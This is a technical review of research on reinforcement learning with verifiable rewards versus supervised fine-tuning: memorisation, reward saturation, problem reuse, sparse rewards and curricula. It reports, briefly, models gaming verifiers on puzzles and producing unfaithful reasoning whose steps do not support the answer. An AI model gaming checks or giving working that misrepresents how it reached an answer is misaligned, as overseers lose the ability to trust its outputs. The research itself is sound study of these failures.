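In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic. Every ten steps, they kept only the strongest component of the change to each weight matrix and discarded the rest. Reward on the training problems was much lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. This suggests that the discarded part had helped mainly with the training problems.

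It did more than store answers. In most of the finished models that Ye and colleagues tested, removing it also lowered scores for general knowledge and safety. For one Qwen model, the safety score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

### Does supervised training memorise more?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They gave a Llama model with 11 billion weights some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

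One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through city streets, using compass directions such as "north" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes to new cities.

| Task and change | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
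|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Routes in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Routes in images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Routes in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT in every comparison, but the paper's title claims more than some of the results support. With new card values in text, reinforcement learning gained 3.5 points and still failed on 85% of the hands. The model could also revise its answer over several rounds using written feedback from the verifier, which carries much more information than a one-bit, right-or-wrong reward. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one round, as ordinary RLVR does, the gain on the text card game was about half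 a point, compared with six points for ten rounds. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling output gave the verifier no usable answer to check, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the training examples. They used the same card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with fixed instructions, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the instructions renamed the moves, for example using 1 for "up".

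Lin and colleagues then showed the model the new names but scored its moves by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training. Giving the moves random names throughout training raised success with new names from zero to between 84% and 92%.

Varying the values of the jacks, queens and kings in training had a similar effect in the card game. When they all counted as 5 in the test, the Qwen model's success rose from 23% to 71%. But when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, values never used in training, varied instructions with bare answers gave only 7%, against 6% with fixed instructions. Adding worked solutions raised this to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places, however, with the Llama version solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban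 puzzles. The worked solutions also came from another model, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general method, but not that it can produce one without such solutions.

Worked solutions matter outside games too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass over the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but much less elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on short solutions, with the long reasoning removed, raised the score to only 48.3%. Training only on long solutions to Countdown puzzles raised it to 53.0%, which suggests that the model had picked up habits such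 as checking and backtracking. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the solutions. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, also attributes the generalization gap to the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close it. GRPO already filters crudely, since problems that the model always or never solves produce no update.

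RLVR can also fail to generalise. Pang and Wang trained a Qwen model to find inputs that would make a small program produce a given output. On unseen programs of the same kind, the model was right about 90% of the time and usually worked the inputs out step by step. On programs that changed the length of the text, its accuracy fell to 6%, and it often resorted to trying every possibility until it ran out of space.

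The model had learned a method rather than stored answers, but it dropped the method when the problems got harder. Pang and Wang kept the reward rule the same and changed only the training problems, mixing in an equal number with exactly one solution. This nearly doubled the model's use of step-by-step working on the harder tests.

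## Choosing how many problems to train on and how often to repeat them

Reinforcement learning produced lookup behaviour in video games years before anyone used it to train language models on mathematics. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that game-playing agents could memorise the mazes they had trained on. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) note in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* that a network trained on a single level usually fails on new ones. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. To find out how many levels prevent overfitting, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer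 than 4,000 levels and noticeably even with 16,000. The best agents played a new level each time, about two million in all.

### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that RLVR on one problem worked about as well as RLVR on 1,209, even though training on one problem might be expected to teach the model only that problem's answer. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights and extra pretraining on mathematics. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6% with either training set. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

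The problem behind those figures is about a circle. Another, which reached 72.8%, asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, and 57.8% of the untrained model's attempts gave that answer. The dataset's label was 12.8, which only 6.3% of attempts gave. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts each, and accuracy against the label approached 100% before step 100. The model had therefore learned to give a slightly wrong answer while getting much better at other problems.

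After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model's solutions to the sail problem became long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. Its solutions to test problems stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860. Bizarre output on a training problem is therefore poor evidence that a model has got worse at other problems.

Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Only 60% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses had an answer in the box that the grading program reads, and up to about 40% ended in repetition. When the researchers rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4%. That accounts for 29 of the 37 points gained with the sail problem, and about two-thirds of the average gain over the six tests. This gain probably came from learning to finish solutions as well as to use the box. A second model that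 looked for the right answer anywhere in the response gave almost the same scores as the grading program, before and after training.

The model could also do much of the mathematics already. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, with no training at all, raised the MATH500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RLVR on that problem. (Qwen models may also have seen some of these test problems in pretraining.)

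The researchers then asked whether the gains after the model mastered its training problem were a form of grokking, which usually depends on weight decay. They used the sail problem and switched parts of the training objective on and off, including an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied output.

| Active parts of the objective | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Reward | 71.8% |
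| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and penalty for moving away from the starting model | 70.8% |
| All of these and an entropy bonus | 74.8% |
| Weight decay and the penalty, without reward | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus alone | 63.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the reward and none came from weight decay, which is good evidence against grokking. Smaller differences in the table mean less, because these are the best scores from each run, and even the run with nothing switched on scored 3.8 points above the untrained model's 36.0%. The entropy bonus alone helped for about 20 steps, probably by fixing the format, before the output became random and the score fell to zero.

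The choice of problem and label also matters. When the researchers cut the sail problem down to "calculate the cube root of 2048", the model scored only 65.4%, no better than with a reward for readable answers. A wrong label does more harm if the model sometimes guesses it, because the model can then learn it. When the researchers kept the full problem but changed its label to 4, which the model sometimes guessed, it learned to answer 4 and scored 57.0% on MATH500. It scored 64.4% when the label was an absurdly large number that it never guessed.

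In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on two problems, one that it rarely solves and one that it rarely fails. GRPO gives rare outcomes large advantages, so this pair should provide strong positive and negative signals. Pass@8 on the AIME 2025 contest was 22.2%, compared with 16.8% after training on two problems chosen by an older method. However, the hard training problem came from AIME 2025 itself. The contest has only 30 problems, so memorizing its answer could add up to 3.3 percentage points.

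### Repeating a larger set

Developers often have a few thousand problems and want to know whether to collect more or repeat the ones they have. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times each problem was used (the reuse factor). A run with a reuse factor of 25 therefore had one twenty-fifth as many different problems as a run that used each problem once. All the problem sets had the same mix of difficulty.

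Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly worsen error rates on new problems, but at 100 repetitions the models clearly overfitted. For similar models and problems, training on 2,000 problems 25 times each should therefore work about as well as training on 50,000 different problems once.

That result does not show that all 25 passes are worthwhile. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Success on the training problems and on MATH500 both rose for the first five passes. Training success then rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the MATH500 score stayed near 72%.

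The later passes also lowered the average pass@256 on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. It fell from 75.2% at pass 5 to 70.6% at pass 20, and the untrained model had scored 79.7%. Average pass@1 barely changed over the same period, from 37.3% to 37.7%.

Stored answers could explain why training success rose without any gain on new problems, but they don't directly explain why pass@256 fell on problems outside the training set. Chen and colleagues suggest that each update favours whichever successful approach the model already uses most, so less common approaches disappear, including some that were the only way to solve certain problems. By the end, the model was solving 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16.0%, so it had little left to learn from most of them. The model learned, mostly early in training, to solve some problems it had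 originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with 17,000 training problems. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy and pass@32 on AIME 2024 stopped improving at around step 140. Between some pairs of checkpoints, the model stopped solving as many as 35% of the validation problems. Some of this must be sampling noise, because a problem that the model solves once in 32 attempts on average will go unsolved in 36% of sets of 32 attempts.

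In Ye and colleagues' Countdown comparison, a large difference in training reward came with only a small difference in test accuracy, which they call implicit reward overfitting. Higher training reward is therefore weak evidence of a better model, even when two runs use the same problems. Ye and colleagues also suggest that this overfitting explains the fall in pass@k, but the Countdown comparison measured only accuracy, so it supports that explanation only indirectly.

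Repetition can help, at least in supervised training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo model on long worked solutions. Training 128 times on 400 solutions beat training once on 51,200 by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. Gains stopped once the model could predict almost every token of its training solutions. Much of the benefit seems to have come from learning to finish responses, since models completed only 24% of them after one pass but 89% after 32. Too much repetition hurt a smaller Qwen model, whose average score fell from 29.1% after eight passes to 12.4% after 128.

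### Reward saturation and the starting model

Reward saturation is the point at which reward on the training problems stops rising. Rahman and colleagues define it precisely. If *r*(*t*) is the average training reward at step *t* and the run lasts *T* steps, the saturation step is the first *t*, no later than *T* − 50, at which

*r*(*t*) ≥ 0.99 × the highest average reward in the run.

A developer can calculate this only after the run, because the highest reward is not known until then. It also doesn't measure how high the reward is, so a run that levels off at 60% has saturated just as much as one that levels off at 100%.

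Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on between 8 and 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles. They first sampled 16 attempts at each problem and kept only those with at least one success and one failure. With eight mathematics problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 gain by then | Largest later MATH500 gain | Gain on a science test by saturation |
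|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 0.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | none | 3.9 points |

Llama mastered the eight problems more than five times as fast as Qwen2.5-Math but gained only about a third as much on MATH500. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that master their training problems slowly are learning something general, while those that master them quickly are memorising.

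Fast saturation is a useful warning sign, but the saturation step does not predict the size of the gain. The ordinary Qwen model saturated well before the mathematics version but gained slightly more on MATH500. On one type of algorithmic puzzle, a larger Llama model saturated after 29 steps and gained 10.1 points, while a Qwen model took 150 steps and gained 8.3. On another type, the Llama model gained 1.8 points and the Qwen model gained 19.8.

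The number of problems mattered little at first. When the Qwen2.5-Math run with eight problems saturated, the run with 2,048 problems was 1.1 points behind it on the mathematics tests. Even at the end of training, Qwen's results in mathematics and science hardly depended on the number of problems, whereas Llama needed at least 512 problems for meaningful gains. Qwen also did better with more problems on the algorithmic puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Whether more problems help therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining covered the subject, rather than on anything specific to Qwen.

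The best evidence that Llama stored answers comes from training on wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers to 2,048 problems with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as before. Qwen's performance held up at 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama's fell at 50%. Yet Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost as fast with 90% wrong labels as with none. No correct method gives those wrong answers, so Llama must have learned either the individual answers or some common mistakes that lead to them.

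In the one-example study, by contrast, making 60% of the labels wrong in the 1,209-problem set lowered Qwen's MATH500 score only from 73.6% to 71.8%. Those wrong labels were random changes to the right answer. The model would seldom write them, so most provided no reward. Rahman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model already gave often, so it could be rewarded for them and learn them.

### Whether the working supports the answer

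Reasoning is faithful when the written steps support the final answer. A rollout whose steps work towards 824 but whose final answer is 834 is unfaithful, even though the verifier accepts that answer. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response's steps were consistent with its answer and sufficient to justify it. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers had supporting steps much less often than Qwen's.

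Llama saturated quickly even though its responses were more varied than Qwen's, which counts against the explanation that it had stopped trying different approaches. But most of the variety was in responses whose steps did not support the answer. More varied output is therefore not enough to show that a model is still learning.

Faithfulness was a weaker predictor in other subjects. In science, nearly all correct answers from every model had supporting steps, and on the algorithmic puzzles Llama and Qwen-Math had similar rates of faithfulness. Rahman and colleagues had to measure variety among only the faithful responses to distinguish the models there. This combined measure fits all three subjects, but the evidence is limited because it covers so few models and subjects.

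A judge that reads only the text also can't tell how the model found its answer. If a model recalls 834 and then writes out a correct addition, the judge will rate the response as faithful. So a low rate of faithful responses is a good reason to suspect stored answers, but a high rate does not rule them out.

### Preparing a weak starting model

Rahman and colleagues also tried to fix Llama before RLVR. They pretrained some copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned each copy on solutions to the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces, which include all the working, or only the final written solutions. Finally, they ran RLVR under three difficult conditions: only eight problems, 70% wrong labels, or a reward for matching the model's own most common answer.

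| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Most common answer as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining and reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |
| Reasoning traces only | Modest gain | Little or none | Modest gain |
| Further pretraining and final solutions | Little or none | Modest gain | Little or none |
| Final solutions only | None | None | None |

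The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama did not improve under any of the three conditions. Reasoning traces also made the model's responses more faithful and delayed saturation, as the researchers had predicted. But traces teach other things too, such as the checking and backtracking that Ren and colleagues observed after supervised training, so the experiment shows that traces help but not that faithfulness is the reason.

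This is an expensive repair. A developer who can afford 52 billion tokens of further pretraining can probably find more than eight problems.

### Why the studies disagree

The reuse factor alone does not predict when a model will stop improving. The table below gives each run's reuse factor when the result appeared. For the one-example study and the study by Rahman and colleagues, the reuse factors are calculated from the batch size and the number of steps.

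| Study and model | Different problems | Reuse factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-example study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | about 179,000 | Test scores still rising slightly |
| One-example study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,209 | about 106 | Test scores stopped rising |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8 | about 2,400 | Saturated after a large gain |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8 | 440 | Saturated after a small gain |
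| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | varied | 25 | No significant loss |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | varied | 100 | Clear overfitting |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 7,500 | 5 | pass@1 stopped rising |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 7,500 | 20 | pass@256 had fallen |

The range is huge partly because the model usually learns nothing from visiting a problem it has already mastered. Most of the 179,000 visits therefore had little effect.

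Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues made different comparisons, which helps explain why they appear to disagree about whether 20 passes are too many. Tan and colleagues compared repeated problems with new ones for the same total amount of training, while Chen and colleagues compared more training with less on the same problems. Tan and colleagues' error rate is also based on single attempts, so it would not reveal a fall in pass@256.

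The disagreement about gains after saturation is harder to resolve. In the one-example study, training on the sail problem added 3.4 points to the six-test average between steps 100 and 1,540, and the circle problem added 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Rahman and colleagues found that the same Qwen model gained at most 1.5 points on MATH500 after saturation.

The entropy bonus probably explains part of this. In the one-example study, training without it brought little improvement after step 150, and the training objective that Rahman and colleagues give has no entropy bonus. The bonus encourages varied output, so the model occasionally fails a problem it has mastered, and those failures keep the updates going. If the model succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight rollouts contain a failure. With 128 groups per step, the model can still learn from about five of them.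 Cobbe and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun, where making the agents' actions more random improved generalisation more than weight decay did.

The studies also measured from different points. The one-example study started counting at step 100 for the sail problem, while Qwen2.5-Math did not saturate on eight problems until step 302, so some gains that the first study counted as late might have counted as early in the other. The one-example study also chose its best checkpoints by their test scores, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. This selection could account for much of the 3.4-point gain, but probably not all of the 9.9 points. Learning after saturation therefore seems possible, though a developer should not count on it.

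The two studies also differ on how much Llama can learn from a few problems. In the one-example study, training on one problem raised Llama's MATH500 score by 5.0 points, while training on 1,209 problems raised it by 2.4. Scores started to fall before step 200 in almost all the Llama runs. Rahman and colleagues found a 10.8-point gain from eight problems, but they averaged scores over 16 randomly sampled responses, while the one-example study scored only the model's single most likely response. A model that only becomes more consistent can raise its average over sampled responses without improving its most likely response.

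### What to choose and which curves to watch

For a model with strong pretraining in the subject, one or two thousand varied problems are probably enough. In the one-example study, training on 1,209 problems gave an average score of 35.9% over the six tests, and training on 7,500 gave 36.7%. Training on one or two problems makes sense only when no others are available, because it does not save computation. For a model with weak pretraining in the subject, the results from Rahman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on reasoning traces first, then training on at least 512 problems.

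A reuse factor of up to 25 is a reasonable limit for mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Problems with only a few possible answers need a lower limit because the model will soon earn rewards through lucky guesses. Checking for a plateau after about five passes is worthwhile, but stopping there can lower pass@1. In a variant of GRPO-style training that gave successes less weight, Chen and colleagues found that stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised OlympiadBench pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

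Another option is to stop training on problems the model already solves in at least six of eight rollouts. In the same variant, this gave 77.2% pass@256 and 37.9% pass@1 on OlympiadBench, both close to the best results. On MinervaMath, however, it lowered pass@1 by 3.9 points.

During the run, a developer should plot training reward beside accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The combination is much more useful than either curve alone:

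| Training reward | Accuracy on new problems | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | A better method, or better formatting | Continue, and check how many answers are readable |
| Rising | Flat | Stored answers, or more consistent use of known methods | Stop, or add new problems |
| Flat | Rising | Learning after saturation | Continue while accuracy rises |
| Flat | Flat | Little left to learn from this set | Stop, and improve the starting model or the problems |

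Three more curves help explain the first two. If the share of responses with a readable final answer rises along with accuracy, much of the gain may be formatting. If pass@k falls at a large *k* while pass@1 stays flat, an earlier checkpoint is probably more useful to anyone who can check several answers. If few correct rollouts contain steps that support their answers, the model may be memorizing answers even though its reward looks good.

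The problems used for these curves should be separate from the final test, because choosing the best of many checkpoints by test score inflates the result. A developer can also run a short pilot to see how easily a model stores answers. The developer trains one copy on correct labels and another on the model's own common wrong answers, then compares how fast the reward rises. If it rises at nearly the same rate for both copies, as it did for Llama, a rising reward on the real problems is very weak evidence that the model is learning a method.

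## Training on problems the model almost never solves

GRPO can learn from a problem only when some rollouts succeed and others fail, which is why Rahman and colleagues trained only on such problems. This leaves out the problems the model can't yet solve, and there can be many. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a correct answer on fewer than half of a standard set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

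Reward sparsity means that almost no rollout earns a reward. This may stall training or leave the model learning mostly from lucky guesses.

### No signal, or a signal made of guesses

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts provides no reward signal is, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes,

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With eight rollouts, this probability is under 1% when *p* is one half, but 92% when *p* is 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because every rollout failed. More steps would not have helped. If the training objective also penalises moving away from the starting model, that penalty still acts when the reward signal vanishes. *VeriGate* warns that the model may then drift or get worse on hard problems.

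Rare successes can do more harm than none, because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success even if it was a guess. Suppose a problem has a three-digit answer, which a random guess gets right once in 900 attempts. If sound reasoning succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 90% of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning. If it succeeds only once in 10,000, about 8% do. Sparse rewards therefore favour guessing when a guess is more likely to succeed than sound reasoning. They only stall training when a guess has almost no chance of succeeding, as is usually the case when a program has to pass many tests.

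*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each of three levels of difficulty. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Training on a hard problem, which the model had failed in all eight attempts before training, sometimes improved accuracy but often reduced it. In one harmful case, a geometry problem, the model wrote only the final answer, 40, and the verifier accepted it.

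These runs repeated a single problem, so training could reward the same lucky answer repeatedly. Lucky guesses should do less harm when training keeps introducing new problems.

GRPO's comparison of successes with failures also gives some protection against bad methods. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study that could check every step, found that fine-tuning only on successful attempts built up many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning kept them rare. But this protection is weak when a group has only one success. Difficulty can also lead models to other shortcuts. On the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues found that models gamed the verifier mostly on medium and hard tasks, where finding the rule takes more work.

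### An invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before training. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems. For this test they needed a task that pretraining could not have covered, so they invented a small programming language for Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010.

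A Manufactoria program describes a factory that accepts or rejects robots, each carrying a strip of coloured tape. A "puller" removes the first colour and sends the robot to a step that depends on that colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end of the tape. In the HAS family of problems, the factory must accept a robot if a given pattern, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR), appears anywhere on its tape.

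Sun and colleagues used 742 HAS problems for training and 100 for testing. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% at pass@128. They then compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% passed every test for about 450 more steps, then a jump to nearly 100% |

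Each step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would write one fully correct program every 13 steps. Over the flat stretch of 450 steps, the model generated about 346,000 rollouts, and each training problem came up about 29 times.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the flat stretch before the jump. Putting earlier successful programs back into later groups made the jump come sooner but slowed the rise that followed. Telling the model which tests it had failed also made the jump come sooner, but training became less stable, and the model sometimes kept its wrong program despite the feedback.

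### What the model learned

For BRRR, the untrained model's program looks for B, R, R and R in turn and rejects the robot at the first mismatch. It also leaves out instruction names that the language requires. The trained model's program returns to an earlier stage after a mismatch. On the tape BRBRRR, both programs read B and R, then find a B where the pattern has an R. The untrained model's program would reject the robot there, but the trained model's program treats that B as a possible new start, reads the next three Rs, and correctly accepts.

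This is good evidence that the model learned a procedure. A program memorized for the pattern BRRR is wrong for GGRBB, so memorizing 742 programs would not solve the test problems. The model is also unlikely to have recalled solutions from pretraining, because the language was new and solutions to the original game existed only as images.

This result is weaker evidence that RLVR invented a method. The untrained model had already proposed tracking progress through the pattern with a set of states, a standard technique in computer science. Training may mainly have taught it to use that technique correctly in an unfamiliar language. A score of 0% at pass@128 also does not rule out some ability. Even 12,800 failures (128 on each of 100 problems) are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02%.

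### Why this jump is not ordinary grokking

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it differs from supervised grokking. In the modular arithmetic experiments, networks got almost every training problem right long before they learned the rule. In the Manufactoria run, reward on the training problems was close to zero until the jump. The model had no memorised table for the rule to replace, so weight decay shrinking such a table cannot explain the jump.

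The result therefore gives no new reason to keep training a model that already earns full reward from stored answers.

Similar jumps occurred with a 14-billion-weight Nemotron model and on a second Manufactoria family, REGEX. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump.

### Where transfer fails

Sun and colleagues ran the transfer tests on a different task, BouncingSim, so the results do not show how far the Manufactoria skill extends. In BouncingSim, the model writes a program that predicts where objects will be after bouncing inside containers. The model could already solve some of the 6,000 basic problems, so it trained on them with the all-or-nothing reward for 300 steps. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

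| Test | Change from training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 70–85% |
| Exploratory, easy | Somewhat harder scenes, for example with faster objects | 50–75% |
| Exploratory, medium | Harder scenes | 15–50% |
| Exploratory, hard | Much harder scenes | Below 10% |
| Compositional | Two features practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity | 60–70% |
| Transformative | Special starting conditions that make an object repeat its path exactly | Near zero |

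The compositional result is the most encouraging, because the model almost never solved these combinations before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this easier, because a program can combine code for moving walls with code for gravity. The transformative result is harder to reconcile with the model having learned a general method. A fully correct simulator would handle a repeating path like any other, so the model's programs were probably reliable only for the kinds of motion it had practised.

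### How easier problems can unlock harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such plateaus and jumps. The task is like applying a list of *L* twists to a Rubik's cube and reporting the final position. The model can already perform any single twist but has to learn which one on the list comes next. It earns a reward only if the final position is right.

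Let *d* be the number of possible positions. Let Δ measure how reliable the model is at one step. It is the probability of the correct next position minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. To a good approximation,

success rate = 1/*d* + (1 − 1/*d*) × Δ^*L*

training signal ∝ Δ^*L* × (1 − Δ).

The term 1/*d* is the chance of a lucky guess. It does not depend on Δ, so lucky guesses earn some reward but do not push the model towards better steps. The factor Δ^*L* keeps the signal from long problems tiny until single steps are reliable, and the factor 1 − Δ shrinks the signal from problems of every length once steps are reliable.

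The table gives the signal, multiplied by 1,000, for three problem lengths. It uses the same Δ for all three, although in the full theory longer problems have a lower Δ at the same point in training.

| Δ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 65.5 | 21.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 59.0 | 34.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

If the training set mixes 5-step and 10-step problems, the longer ones provide a useful signal by the time Δ reaches 0.8, and the shorter ones still provide a strong one. The model progresses smoothly from the shorter problems to the longer ones. If the set mixes 5-step and 100-step problems, the long ones provide almost no signal even when Δ is 0.9. Training on the short problems has to raise Δ most of the way to 0.99 while their own signal fades. Success on the 100-step problems stays near zero for a long time and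 then rises quickly.

The theorem on mixed difficulty measures this wait, from 99% success at one length to 1% success at the next. Let *R* be the ratio between neighbouring lengths, *L*max the longest length, η the learning rate, and *C* a constant that depends on the pretrained single-step skill. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

- if *R* grows without limit as *d* grows, the wait is about (*L*max/η) × *d*^(*C* − 1)
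- if *R* is at least 2 but stays bounded, the wait is at most about (*L*max/η) × *d*^((1 − *C*/(*C* + *R*))*C* − 1).

For example, with *d* = 100 and *C* = 6, the power of *d* is 10 billion in the first case. In the second, it is 10,000 for *R* = 6 and 10 for *R* = 2. The theorem applies to very large *d* and leaves out constants, so these numbers illustrate the scaling but do not predict step counts. Huang and colleagues call the smooth progression an implicit curriculum, because easier problems prepare the model for harder ones without anyone scheduling them.

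They also tested the idea on multiplication with real language models. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers brought accuracy above 90% within 100 steps, but training only on five-digit numbers left it at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose on one harder length after another. When the gaps were large, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

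The theory does not cover lookup tables. Its model chooses operations by their position in the list, and training does not change the part that performs them, so the model cannot store answers to particular problems. The theory also varies difficulty only through the number of steps, while real problems can be hard for other reasons, such as needing a rare fact. It may still help explain the Manufactoria jump, because HAS patterns vary in length from RYY to GGRBB, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether learning short patterns made long ones solvable.

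### Which easier problems help

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequent rewards are not enough for a model to learn. In its task, the model sees two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Only two answers are possible, so an untrained model is often right by chance. Yet the paper proves that a simple transformer's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in the chain's length if every training problem starts far from the end. A model that hops between chains at random ends up right about as often as wrong, so a single good step makes almost no difference to its reward. If enough problems start near the end, the model learns to follow the links one by one, and this works on longer chains too.

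They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. Training on complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and training on 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though the model had never practised problems above complexity 10. Training only on very simple problems did not work. In a version with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed the values forward, which is strong evidence that the model had learned a procedure. However, 52.9% is far from the complete failure the theorem describes, so the simple examples improved learning here but may not have been essential.

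*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows how problems that are too easy can teach the wrong behaviour. The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. It never succeeded when the network had ten branches of ten points each. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them score individual steps, and they failed because those scores also depend on some attempts succeeding.

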